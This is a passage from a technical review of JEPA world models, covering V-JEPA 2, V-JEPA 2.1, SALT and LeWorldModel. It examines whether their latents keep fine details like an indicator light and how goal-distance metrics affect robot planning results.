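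A test on kitchen videos shows a similar pattern. From a clip that ended one second before an action, the probe predicted the verb, the noun and the combined action. The score is the percentage of cases in which the right answer was among the probe's top five predictions, averaged over categories. V-JEPA 2 scored 63.6 for verbs and 57.1 for nouns. It beat the previous best system, which used a large language model, by 8.0 points on verbs but only 2.9 on nouns.

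In one failure that Assran and colleagues illustrate, the model's guesses included "close door" and "put down spices package", but the object was a package of tea. The guesses suited the scene, and one named the right kind of container but not its contents, which matter most to a person who wants tea.

A single example cannot show that the encoder dropped the difference, because the packaging may have been illegible in the video, or the probe's training data may have included too few packages of tea. Some noun errors were due to image size, since raising the resolution from 256 to 384 pixels increased the noun score from 55.7 to 57.1.

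Resolution also mattered when the researchers connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model. They first repeated each still image to make a video, as in the encoder's training, but found that the system could not extract fine-grained information this way. They then cut large images into tiles and encoded each tile separately. V-JEPA 2-AC does not use tiles and encodes whole frames of 256 by 256 pixels. An indicator light five pixels across in a photograph 1,280 pixels wide would shrink to one pixel before encoding.

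### V-JEPA 2.1 and the visible patches

In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test how well V-JEPA 2's latents describe individual places in an image. In segmentation, the probe assigns a category such as "wall" or "table" to every part of the image. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. In depth estimation, the probe predicts each point's distance from the camera. V-JEPA 2 did poorly on both tasks, and maps of its latents looked noisy and fragmented.

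The researchers traced the weakness to V-JEPA 2's loss. The predictor produces an output for every patch, but the loss includes only the outputs for hidden patches. The latent of a visible patch therefore doesn't have to describe that patch, and the encoder can instead use it to collect information about the whole scene if this helps to predict the hidden parts.

V-JEPA 2.1 adds a loss on the visible patches:

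$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_i}}\,\big\lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x),\Delta_y)_i-\mathrm{sg}(\bar E_\theta(y)_i)\big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $C$ is the set of visible patches, $d_i$ is the distance from patch $i$ to the nearest hidden patch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. The other symbols mean the same as in V-JEPA's loss. Visible patches next to a hidden region get the most weight.

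The following table shows how the results changed as Mur-Labadia and colleagues added each part of the new recipe to a V-JEPA 2 encoder with 300 million parameters.

| Training recipe | Segmentation score | Depth error (metres) | Something-Something (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 22.2 | 0.682 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| + loss on visible patches | 33.8 | 0.474 | 62.5 | 72.6 |
| + losses at several layers | 38.6 | 0.463 | 72.1 | 80.8 |
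| + more images, processed separately from video | 41.4 | 0.415 | 72.6 | 81.6 |
| + 2 billion parameters | 47.1 | 0.365 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| + final phase at higher resolution | 47.9 | 0.307 | 77.7 | 85.5 |

The new loss immediately improved the local description but lowered scores on both recognition tests by about ten points. The researchers suggest that the model can satisfy the loss too easily by copying the visible latents. When they gave every visible patch a weight of 1, accuracy on Something-Something fell to 51.1%, and the segmentation score was only 24.6.

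Applying both losses to three intermediate layers as well as the last recovered most of the lost accuracy. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report that this lets local information reach the last layers, so segmentation and depth probes no longer need the intermediate layers. This could help a planner that compares only last-layer latents.

The largest V-JEPA 2.1 model has twice as many parameters as V-JEPA 2's largest, but most of the local improvement appears even between models of the same size. With a billion parameters each, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 47.8 on segmentation and V-JEPA 2 scored 24.4, while the depth error fell from 0.642 metres in V-JEPA 2 to 0.350 in V-JEPA 2.1. DINOv3, an image encoder with 7 billion parameters, still did better at segmentation, scoring 55.9. Mur-Labadia and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA 2.1's training data contained too few cluttered scenes.

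They also trained a robot planner on the new encoder, following the V-JEPA 2-AC procedure, and tested it on a real arm with a cup. Grasping success rose from 60% to 70% with the same planning settings as before, and to 80% when the planner planned eight steps ahead instead of one, a change that had made the older model worse. Reaching stayed at 100%, and picking up and placing the cup stayed at 80%. Each figure comes from ten tasks, so the 20-point gain amounts to two more successful grasps, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

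The researchers attribute the gain in grasping to the new model encoding depth better, which is plausible because a gripper has to stop at the right distance from the cup. The gain does not show whether the latents encode what is printed on the cup or how full it is.

### Whether the new loss weakens the pressure to discard

The two-bit patch from the theory section shows how the new loss affects an unpredictable detail. If the mask hides the patch, the kettle's light still adds $\beta^2$ to the squared error. If the patch is visible, the main encoder can record the light and the predictor can reproduce it without error. The total error is therefore still lowest at $\beta=0$.

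But no gradient reaches the target encoder, so training does not simply move to that minimum. At any step, the target latent records the light with a fixed weight $\beta$. If the main encoder dropped the light, the squared error on a visible patch would rise from zero to $\beta^2$. V-JEPA 2's training has no such penalty. In Littwin and colleagues' linear model, too, a feature that is identical in context and target has a regression coefficient of $\rho=1$ and reaches full strength at any network depth.

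The loss on visible patches should therefore slow the fading of unpredictable details, and might stop it. It cannot restore a detail that has already vanished from the target, because the main encoder only has to match what the target contains. How much of a detail a real network keeps would depend on $\lambda$, on how often the mask hides the detail, and on what other information the representation has to hold.

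The segmentation and depth results do not settle this. The category and distance of a hidden stretch of counter can usually be inferred from the visible stretch beside it, but the state of an indicator light often cannot be inferred from its surroundings. On the kitchen videos, the noun score fell slightly between models of equal size, from 57.1 to 56.2, and rose to 59.9 only with the larger model. The new recipe clearly helps the latents represent surfaces and outlines, but it is doubtful that it helps distinguish tea from spices.

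### A target encoder trained on pixels

Another way to protect details is to keep the target fixed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking JEPA* with a method called SALT. They first trained a teacher network to reconstruct the hidden pixels of videos, using V-JEPA's masks. They then froze it and trained a student network to predict the teacher's latents for the hidden patches. Because the targets are fixed and differ from one video to the next, the student cannot reduce the loss to zero by collapsing.

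When both methods used the same 3.6 million videos and encoders of 300 million parameters, SALT's student recognised 74.9% of the actions in Something-Something, compared with 68.2% for V-JEPA 2. With 600 million parameters, the gap was smaller, with the student at 75.4% and V-JEPA 2 at 73.4%. On Kinetics, the smaller student scored 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for V-JEPA 2.

The student did not need a particularly good teacher. When training was limited to 240,000 steps in total, the best results came from using only 40,000 of them to train the teacher. A 300-million-parameter teacher also produced a better two-billion-parameter student than larger teachers did. These results count against a strong version of LeCun's case, in which any training on pixels wastes effort, because pixel prediction produced useful targets. The student itself still learned by predicting latents.

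SALT removes one way for details to disappear. When the target encoder is a moving average of the main encoder, details that the main encoder stops encoding are gradually lost from the target too. SALT uses a frozen teacher as the target instead, so any details the teacher encodes are kept, and training the teacher to reconstruct pixels somewhat favors encoding them.

The student, however, is the encoder that people use after training, and its loss covers only hidden patches. The light is either hidden, and so missing from the student's input, or in a visible patch that the student doesn't have to reproduce. Encoding the light therefore lowers the loss only if it helps predict the teacher's latents elsewhere. That could happen if the light helps predict steam, or if the teacher's latents for neighbouring patches contain a trace of the light.

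Combining a frozen teacher with a loss on visible patches would train the student more directly to keep such details. Mur-Labadia and colleagues used this combination to train smaller versions of V-JEPA 2.1, but their teacher was the large V-JEPA 2.1 model, which may already have lost those details. Li and colleagues tested SALT on classification and on telling physically possible videos from impossible ones, and neither task measures how much fine detail the student keeps.

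*LayerLock* (Erdogan, 2025) describes a training method whose targets shift gradually from a network's early layers, which tend to represent simpler visual features, to its deeper ones. The method improved both recognition and detailed local tasks, including with V-JEPA-style prediction. These results, like those from the multi-layer loss in V-JEPA 2.1, suggest that a JEPA describes local structure better when the final layer is not its only target.

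### Counts, markings and indicator lights

The I-JEPA paper includes one fairly direct test of a detail that the visible patches can leave undetermined, the number of objects in a scene. With encoders of the same size, a linear probe counted the objects in computer-generated scenes of simple shapes correctly 86.7% of the time from I-JEPA's latents and 90.5% of the time from MAE's. Both methods scored 72.4% on estimating distance.

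The difference in counting is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small, and MAE had again trained for many more passes through the data. I-JEPA clearly retains most of the information about the number of objects. The shapes are also much larger than an indicator light.

After training on a bigger image collection, an I-JEPA encoder with more parameters and larger patches recognised species more accurately than a smaller one (55.3% against 50.5%) but counted less accurately (86.7% against 88.6%). The paper attributes the drop in counting accuracy to the larger patches. So a bigger model can do better on the usual tests while retaining local detail less well.

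V-JEPA was slightly better than two pixel-predicting encoders of similar size at recognising species, a task where small markings matter. Bardes and colleagues report 67.8% for V-JEPA on a collection of plants and animals, compared with 64.6% and 66.1% for the other two. However, markings are easier to predict than a light. One visible wing of a bird usually indicates the pattern on the other, and the bird's shape often indicates its species.

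The main evaluations of I-JEPA, V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1 and SALT don't separately score printed text, colour, the level of liquid in a container or whether an indicator light is on. Two encoders could therefore get the same scores even if only one of them encoded the state of a kettle's light. The question-answering tests for V-JEPA 2 may include questions about such details, but each reported score averages over many kinds of question. The language model that produces the answers can also get some of them right using only the rest of the scene.

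## How V-JEPA 2-AC plans towards a photograph, and what its robot trials tested

When a person gives V-JEPA 2-AC a photograph of the scene they want, it plans using V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder. The planner can therefore aim only for features that the encoder retained after training on a different task.

### Training the predictor on robot videos

Assran and colleagues trained the new predictor on part of DROID, whose videos show people steering a robot arm by remote control. They used under 62 hours of four-second clips from the left camera. The clips include both failed and successful attempts, and the training used no labels for the task or its outcome.

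Each clip has 16 frames. The encoder turns each frame separately into a 16-by-16 grid of latents, each made up of 1,408 numbers. DROID records seven numbers for the gripper at every frame: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these seven numbers from one frame to the next.

The predictor is a transformer with about 300 million parameters. It receives the latents, gripper states and actions so far and predicts the latents of the next frame. If $z_k$ is the grid of latents for frame $k$, $\hat z_k$ the prediction of it, $s_k$ the gripper state and $a_k$ the action, the loss is

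$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\lVert \hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}\rVert_1+\lVert P_\phi(a_1,a_2;s_1,z_1)-z_3\rVert_1.$$

In the first term, the predictor always starts from the true latents. In the second, it predicts two steps ahead, using its own first prediction as input for the second. This makes errors less likely to build up when the planner looks several actions ahead.

### From a photograph to a movement

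Suppose a person gives the robot a photograph of the kitchen counter with the mug next to the kettle. The encoder turns it into the goal latent $z_g$. The planner then looks for the action $a$ with the smallest goal distance,

$$d(a)=\lVert P_\phi(a;s_k,z_k)-z_g\rVert_1,$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted latent and the goal latent over all 360,448 numbers.

The search uses the cross-entropy method. The planner draws 800 random actions from a bell-shaped distribution, predicts the latent each would lead to, and keeps the ten with the smallest goal distance. It fits a new distribution to those ten and draws again. After ten rounds, or 8,000 predictions, the robot executes the mean of the final distribution. The camera then supplies a new frame and the search starts again. A single action can move the gripper by at most about 13 cm. In the main trials, the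 planner looked only one action ahead. The method also works for sequences of several actions, in which case the robot executes only the first before replanning.

Replanning corrects some of the predictor's errors. In one test, reaching the goal required a 10 cm movement, but the goal distance was smallest for a movement of about 5 cm. A robot that stops short like this can cover the rest of the way in its next steps.

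The goal distance contains no target for the gripper's position or opening, so the planner has to get even those from the photograph. Because the photograph is a single still frame, it cannot show which way something should move, how long it should stay where it is, or what should not happen along the way.

### Photographs with the same latent

Suppose two photographs of the counter, one with the kettle's light on and one with it off, have the same latent. Each action then has the same goal distance whichever photograph is the goal, so the planner ranks the actions identically and, with the same random draws, chooses the same movement, even if one person wanted the light on and the other wanted it off.

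Two lists of 360,448 numbers will rarely match exactly, but the argument also holds approximately. If the goal latents $z_g$ and $z_{g'}$ of two photographs are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|\,\lVert P-z_g\rVert_1-\lVert P-z_{g'}\rVert_1\big|\le\varepsilon$$

for any prediction $P$. An action that beats all others by more than $2\varepsilon$ for one photograph is therefore also the best for the other. A faint trace of the light may be enough for a probe to read its state and still make no difference to what the robot does.

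The argument applies to outcomes as well as to photographs. If the latent does not record the light, a movement that knocks the kettle's switch while putting the mug in the right place scores the same as one that leaves the switch alone, so the planner chooses between them without regard to the switch. Replanning does not help, because the same encoder processes the new camera frames.

### What the encoder keeps becomes part of the goal

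The goal distance weights every number in the latent equally. A person cannot indicate that they care about the mug but not the light from the window, so whatever the encoder records about either becomes part of the goal.

The arm is the clearest case. If the photograph shows the arm resting on the left, the planner tries to reproduce that pose as well as the mug's position. If it shows no arm, like most people's photographs of their kitchens, the goal distance favours moving the arm out of view. The viewpoint matters too, because the distance compares each patch with the patch at the same place in the grid. A phone picture of the counter from another angle would differ from the robot's view almost everywhere, even with every object in its proper place. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) add in *Slot-JEPA* that such a distance can be insensitive to how far an object still has to move.

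Lighting is an exogenous feature, and if a difference in lighting simply added a constant to the goal distance, it would not affect which action is best. But lighting and the mug's position may influence the same numbers. As a simple linear model, let $m$ be the error in the mug's position, $u_c$ the sensitivity of number $c$ to that error, and $\ell_c$ the shift in that number caused by different lighting. The goal distance is then

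$$\sum_c |u_c m+\ell_c|,$$

which is smallest when $m$ is the weighted median of the values $-\ell_c/u_c$, with weights $|u_c|$. If lighting leaves more than half of the weight unaffected, the median is zero and the mug still belongs in the right place. If lighting affects more than that, the best plan may be to put the mug in the wrong place, because the error partly cancels the effect of the lighting. A sum of squares would be less robust, since even a few affected numbers would usually shift its minimum.

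### One patch among 256

A feature that changes the latent of only one patch affects 1,408 of the 360,448 terms in the goal distance, or 1/256 of them. Suppose that switching on the kettle's light shifts the numbers in its patch by 0.2 on average. A light in the wrong state then adds about 280 to the goal distance. Suppose also that a gripper slightly out of place shifts the numbers in 20 patches by only 0.02 each, which adds about 560. With these invented but not implausible figures, the planner would prioritize correcting the gripper over the light.

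With squared differences instead of absolute ones, the light would add 56 to the distance and the gripper 11, reversing their order. Absolute differences give no extra weight to a large change concentrated in one place, which puts small, distinct features at a disadvantage.

The amount one patch can contribute may also be limited. *vjepa2-hwm*, a third-party model for planning with V-JEPA 2-AC, rescales the 1,408 numbers of each predicted patch to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, to match the encoder's convention. Two rescaled patches can differ by at most 2 per number on average, or 2,816 in total. A change in lighting that shifted every number in the other 255 patches by 0.008 would add more than this total.

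The predictor's training loss is a sum over the same 360,448 numbers, so the light has little weight there too. Even if the encoder records the light perfectly, learning that pressing the switch turns it on reduces the predictor's loss only slightly, especially if few of the robot videos show anything similar. The light can influence a plan only if the encoder records it, the predictor correctly predicts how actions change it, and larger differences don't outweigh its contribution to the goal distance.

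This arithmetic assumes that each latent describes only its own patch. But the encoder mixes information between patches, so the light might slightly shift the latents of the whole kettle, or of the steam above it, and count for much more than 1/256. It might also count for less if the latent at the light's position mostly describes the rest of the kitchen. Mur-Labadia and colleagues' findings about visible patches suggest that it could. Measuring the distance between the latents of two photographs that differ only in the light would settle this.

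### What the predictor outputs when the result is uncertain

As in Bardes and colleagues' derivation, the predictor's best guess is the median, but the context is now the frames so far plus the robot's action. Suppose one number in the latent is 1 if the kettle's light will be on after the action and 0 if it will be off, and let $p$ be the probability that it will be on given this context. A prediction $y$ between 0 and 1 has an expected error of

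$$p(1-y)+(1-p)y=p+(1-2p)y.$$

This is lowest at $y=0$ if $p$ is below one half and at $y=1$ if $p$ is above one half. The predictor therefore outputs the more likely result as though that result were certain.

If the goal photograph shows the light on, an action with a 40% chance of switching it on has the same goal distance as one with no chance, and a 60% chance gives the same distance as certainty. With squared error, the predictions would be the probabilities, so the planner could distinguish these cases.

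When an action has several possible outcomes, an object can vanish from the prediction. Suppose a push leaves the mug in one of three places, each with probability one third. Each place is empty two times out of three, so the median prediction for every patch is an empty counter. The predicted result is therefore as far from the goal as that of a push that sweeps the mug onto the floor.

Real latents are less tidy than this. Their numbers take many values and mix several features, and a trained network only approximates the median. Still, the predictor seems to handle common interactions sensibly. When Assran and colleagues turned its predictions into pictures, a cup moved with a closed gripper and stayed where it was when the gripper made the same movements while open. But after several steps, the predicted cup was slightly lower than the real one.

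### The trials in two laboratories

The researchers tested the planner, without further training, on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory and varied conditions such as the object's location and the arm's starting pose. The table gives success rates in percent. Octo, the comparison system in the last column, learned to imitate recorded robot movements and also accepts goal images.

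| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, average | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 70 | 60 | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 30 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Move a held cup | 90 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Move a held box | 80 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 80 | 50 | 65 | 10 |

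These are impressive results for a system trained without data from either laboratory, but with only 20 trials per task, the success rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 43 to 82% for grasping a cup and about 11 to 47% for grasping a box. Picking up and placing the box also succeeded far more often than grasping it, even though the robot has to grasp the box to place it. Unless this gap is due to chance, the two tasks must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the goal images or starting positions.

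V-JEPA 2-AC did less well in a later test in a third laboratory. In *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes*, Yin, Ou and colleagues (2026) used the published weights on their own Franka arm and mirrored the camera images to resemble the view from DROID's left camera. The arm reached its target in seven of ten trials and grasped a cup in four of ten. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model with only seven practice photographs of the scene in its prompt, did about as well, with seven successful reaches and three grasps.

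### Planning with a video generator

Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generation model that they fine-tuned on DROID and used with the same search method. This comparison is more directly relevant to LeCun's argument against generative models. In the second laboratory, Cosmos succeeded in 80% of the reaching trials and 20% of the box grasps, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task.

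Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. Cosmos therefore spent about 0.3 seconds on each candidate, 150 times as long as V-JEPA 2-AC's 0.002 seconds. Cosmos is slower partly because it is larger, with 7 billion parameters, but the result clearly supports LeCun's claim that planning by predicting every detail takes a lot of computation. It doesn't show that the details were unnecessary, because Cosmos searched a tenth as many candidates and none of the tasks depended on the kind of detail that V-JEPA 2 might have dropped.

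### The photographs of intermediate steps

For the pick-and-place tasks, the robot received three photographs. The first showed the gripper holding the object, the second the object near its destination, and the third the object in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) compares this to the way people learn by visual imitation. The comparison is apt because the extra photographs demonstrate the main stages of the task.

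*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a follow-up from Meta and several universities, measured how much these photographs contribute. The researchers trained a planner with the V-JEPA 2-AC recipe on about 130 hours of robot video and gave it only the final photograph. It failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. With one additional photograph of the grasp, it succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. (Each set of 50 consisted of ten arrangements repeated five times, and without the additional photograph all five repeats always had the same outcome.)

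The planner fails with a single photograph because the arm has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. If the photograph shows the arm beside the mug's destination, reaching for the mug takes the arm further from its photographed pose, while the mug's contribution to the goal distance stays the same until the mug moves. The paper adds a second predictor that plans over longer periods and supplies its own intermediate latents. With this addition, the robot succeeded in 70% of the cup trials and 60% of the box trials from one photograph.

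A kettle's light would be a clearer case of the same problem. The light would add the same amount to the goal distance until the arm pressed the switch, so it would not help the planner find a way to the switch. Using a photograph of the gripper on the switch as an intermediate goal would solve this, even if the encoder did not record the light at all. Success would then show that the person had broken down the task well, but would be no evidence that the light was part of the goal.

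### Sensitivity to the camera

The robot's commands are movements along fixed axes, but the predictor receives no information about the camera's position. It has to infer which way each command will move the arm from a picture that often doesn't show the robot's base. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand, chose one that worked well, and kept it for every experiment.

The researchers then measured the effect of camera position by moving the camera around the table. At each position, they recorded 200 random movements and had the model infer the action from each pair of successive frames. The inferred directions were rotated relative to the true ones, and the rotation grew almost linearly with the camera's angle. The average error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm. Since the error is mostly a rotation, a short calibration could correct it, but the robot trials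 did not use one.

Because of this sensitivity, a failed trial is limited evidence about the encoder. A gripper may miss the cup's rim by a centimetre because the predictor got a direction wrong, even if the goal latent represents the rim precisely.

### What counted as success

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* scores a trial 1 if the object ended up in the target position and 0 otherwise. Yin and colleagues counted a reach as successful if the gripper stopped within 4 cm of the target, and a grasp if the gripper held the cup. Assran and colleagues measured reaching by the gripper's distance from its goal. They do not state a rule for the other tasks, but those tasks require the robot to hold an object or move it to a particular place.

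A photograph is a good way to specify a place. In experiments with the hierarchical planner, a language-controlled robot model told to put an object on the table picked it up and put it back where it had been, since that surface was also a table. The researchers eventually marked the destination with a plate, which the image-based planner didn't need.

However, an encoder that recorded only the positions of the arm, the gripper and the object could in principle have achieved the same success rates. No trial used two goal photographs that differed only in an indicator light, a printed label or the level of liquid in a cup, so the scores would not have shown whether V-JEPA 2's encoder had dropped all such details. The planner succeeded 80% of the time when given a grasp photograph, and the follow-up paper concludes that its failures without one were not failures of representation. That conclusion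 is convincing for moving cups and boxes, but it doesn't extend to requests in which something other than position matters.

The trials came closest to testing a fine detail when the robot had to grasp the box, the task with the lowest success rate. Assran and colleagues report that this requires precise control of the gripper, whose fingers have to open wide enough to fit around the box. An opening that is slightly too narrow may differ from one that is wide enough by only a few pixels in the goal photograph. Grasping improved with V-JEPA 2.1, which is consistent with the older encoder having recorded such details poorly, but also with the predictor having been inaccurate. The gripper's opening is still an easier case than the kettle's light, because the gripper is in view in most robot videos and the predictor receives its opening as a number at every step.

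## Planning experiments: which retained features the goal distance counts

A planner can miss a feature of the goal photograph because the latent lacks it, because the goal distance gives it too little weight, or because the predictor is wrong about what a movement does.

Each cause can be tested separately. A probe shows whether the latents contain the information. To test whether the distance counts it, researchers can run many candidate plans in a simulator, encode the resulting images, and check whether outcomes closer to the goal also have latents closer to the goal latent. This test doesn't use the predictor, so prediction errors can't affect the result. Comparing the predicted latents with those of the actual outcomes then measures prediction error alone. The last two tests require many outcomes from the same starting point, which are easy to collect in simulation but slow to collect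 on a real robot.

### LeWorldModel as a test model

Most of the experiments that separate these causes use LeWorldModel, the small JEPA from the computer-game experiments. It has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) plan with it by using the same kind of search as V-JEPA 2-AC to minimise the squared distance between the goal latent and the latent predicted for the end of the plan.

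A common task is Push-T, where a simulated agent pushes a block into a given position and orientation. Nonlinear probes recovered both from the latent, with correlations of 0.999 for position and 0.990 for angle. In a harder task, where a robot arm moves a cube, pictures decoded from predicted latents showed the overall scene but did not fully preserve details such as the gripper's angle.

Maes and colleagues also altered videos partway through and measured the model's prediction error after the change. When an object jumped to a random place, the error rose sharply in all three environments. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. If the latent recorded colour strongly, the colour change should have produced a large error. Colour therefore probably adds little to the distance, either because the latent omits it or because it gives it little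 weight. A planner of this kind might barely distinguish a red mug from a blue one.

### Positions that a probe can read but the distance barely counts

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, give a measure of how much a direction in the latent space counts. If latents vary along direction $j$ with variance $\lambda_j$, and $c_j$ and $c'_j$ are the positions of two random latents along it, then

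$$\mathbb{E}\,(c_j-c'_j)^2=2\lambda_j.$$

They call this quantity metric leverage. A probe can scale up a weak signal, but the goal distance uses the signal at its original size.

Their proof constructs a latent of $d_z$ independent numbers, of which $d_q$ record the state of the task with standard deviation $\alpha$. The others have a standard deviation of 1 and nothing to do with the task. A linear probe recovers the state perfectly however small $\alpha$ is, as long as it isn't zero. But the correlation between squared distances in the latent and squared distances in the task state is only

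$$\left(1+\frac{d_z-d_q}{\alpha^4 d_q}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

When six of a latent's 192 numbers record the state, the correlation at $\alpha=0.3$ is 0.02. At $\alpha=1$, where all the numbers have equal spread, it is only 0.18, because the other 186 also add to the distance. SIGReg pushes latents towards this equal spread, so it doesn't make the six state numbers count for more than the rest.

Trained models show the same gap. In Push-T, a linear probe recovered 92% of the variance in the task state from LeWorldModel's latents, but the rank correlation between latent distance and task-state distance was only 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

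The proposed remedy, SCALE, adds a loss equal to one minus the correlation between the two kinds of squared distance, computed over 4,096 pairs of frames at each training step. This trains the encoder to place two frames further apart the more their task states differ. Training requires the true state from the simulator, but planning does not. A control version, Aux, instead adds a small network that predicts the state from the latent. This makes the state easier to read without requiring it to affect the distance.

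The table gives the rank correlation ("alignment") and the percentage of successful trials, averaged over search budgets from 30 to 9,000 candidate plans per decision. Reacher involves a two-jointed arm, Cube involves a robot arm and a cube, and the last two tasks involve navigation.

| Task | Alignment: LeWorldModel | Aux | SCALE | Success: LeWorldModel | Aux | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
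| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 92.7 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 83.4 |

Two-Room is the clearest case of information that was present but underweighted in the goal distance. A linear probe already recovered 99.5% of the variance in the agent's position from LeWorldModel, so very little position information was left to add. Giving position more weight in the distance raised success by 10 points, while Aux raised it by less than one point.

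In Cube, LeWorldModel's latents were missing some information about the gripper's rotation. For one of the two numbers that describe it, probes on the latents did worse than guessing the average. SCALE and Aux both restored this information, and Aux alone gained 4.1 of the 6.5 points that SCALE gained.

On Push-T, Aux did slightly better than SCALE with far lower alignment, so alignment alone doesn't determine success. DINO-WM, a planner that uses a frozen DINOv2 image encoder, is an example of the third cause on the same task. It had an alignment of 0.70 but succeeded in only 51.7% of trials, and its prediction error, relative to the spread of its latents, was eight times LeWorldModel's.

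Hu, Zheng and colleagues also prove a bound that separates weighting from prediction. Suppose the planner picks one of $M$ plans by latent distance. The squared distance of its outcome from the goal state then exceeds that of the best available plan by at most

$$2s_q\sqrt{M(1-\rho)}+\frac{2s_q}{s_z}\,(2CR+R^2).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the squared latent and state distances of the plans' actual outcomes, and $s_z$ and $s_q$ are the standard deviations of those distances. $R$ is the largest prediction error, and $C$ is the largest latent distance between an actual outcome and the goal. The first term is zero if the latent distance tracks the task perfectly, and the second is zero if the predictions are exact. The bound is a weak guarantee, since with 300 plans and $\rho=0.9$ the first term alone is about 11 standard deviations.

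SCALE requires someone to list the relevant variables before training, and the kettle's light would have to be on that list to count. On most tasks, SCALE concentrated the latents' variance in fewer directions, which mostly encoded the listed variables, so an unlisted light would probably count for less than it would without SCALE.

### Whether the distance ranks plans correctly

A planner only needs to put candidate plans in the right order. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicted goal distance gives that order. For each of 30 start-goal pairs in Push-T, they drew 64 random action sequences and ranked them by predicted goal distance. They then executed the same sequences in the simulator, ranked them by actual distance to the goal state, and calculated the rank correlation between the two.

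LeWorldModel's average correlation was 0.28 after one pass through the training data, and its planner succeeded in 49.3% of trials. Also training it to predict the action from two successive latents raised the correlation to 0.42 and the success rate to 64.0%. A version called DA-LeWM, which adds to this by predicting the action from the current and goal latents, had a correlation of 0.41 and succeeded in 92.7% of trials. Probe scores for the variants differed by at most 0.03, so they did not predict these differences in success.

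The rank correlation does not fully explain the differences either, because it stayed the same while success rose from 64.0 to 92.7%. Much of that gain came from faster learning. After ten passes through the data, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once.

Their most troubling result is that the rank correlation nearly vanished by the end of the search. For LeWorldModel, it fell from 0.40 among the first random plans to 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the final 30. DA-LeWM started higher, at 0.54, but also ended near zero. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the actual distance also includes the agent's velocity, which a single goal image cannot show. The low correlation may do no harm if all 30 plans push the block close enough to its target. Small features are more vulnerable, because if every surviving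 plan puts the mug in the right place, the only important difference left may be whether a plan knocks the kettle's switch.

A simple condition guarantees the right order for two plans. Let $c_i$ and $c_j$ be the actual distances from the goal after plans $i$ and $j$, with $c_i$ the smaller. Suppose the encoder turns an actual distance $c$ into a latent distance between $\mu c$ and $Lc$, and each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The planner then prefers plan $i$ whenever

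$$\mu c_j>Lc_i+2\varepsilon.$$

If the encoder ignores a feature that is part of the actual distance, $\mu$ is zero and the condition never holds.

This study ranked plans by their predicted latents, so a low correlation could come from poor weighting or poor prediction. Ranking the encoded images of the actual outcomes would separate the two causes.

### Upright and tipped cups

In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026), the feature is whether a cup has fallen over, which most people would care about. The agent can push a simulated cup on a table lightly or hard. A hard push moves the cup twice as far as a light one but has a 0.8 probability of tipping it over. If the cup tips over, water appears on the table and no further action has any effect.

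Hu trained small encoders on 32-by-32-pixel images from 50,000 random steps, each with one of three safeguards against collapse: a slowly updated target encoder, VICReg, or the SIGReg loss of LeWorldModel. With each safeguard, planning succeeded in at least 96% of trials when the goal was three steps away, but it failed in 38 to 52% of trials when the goal was forty steps away, mostly because the cup tipped over.

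To check whether poor predictions caused the planning failures, Hu replaced the predictor with the true physics, simulating each action sequence eight times and averaging the scores. Planning still failed in 54% of trials with LeWorldModel and 46% with VICReg, so the fault must lie in the distance between latents.

It is less clear whether the latents lacked the information or merely gave it too little weight. A plot of the two directions in which the latents varied most showed tipped cups mixed with upright ones. These directions dominate the distance, but the other 30 could still have recorded the difference. In LeWorldModel, the size of the change in the latent barely distinguished tipping from an ordinary slide. With the slow target encoder, it distinguished them well. That latent therefore contained some trace of the event, but planning still failed. A probe for "tipped" would have helped,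 but Hu did not report one.

Hu's alternative, Sense, trains the encoder to recognise which of many states came later in the same recording. It uses a distance that depends on direction,

$$d(x\to y)=\sum_i \max(0,\,y_i-x_i),$$

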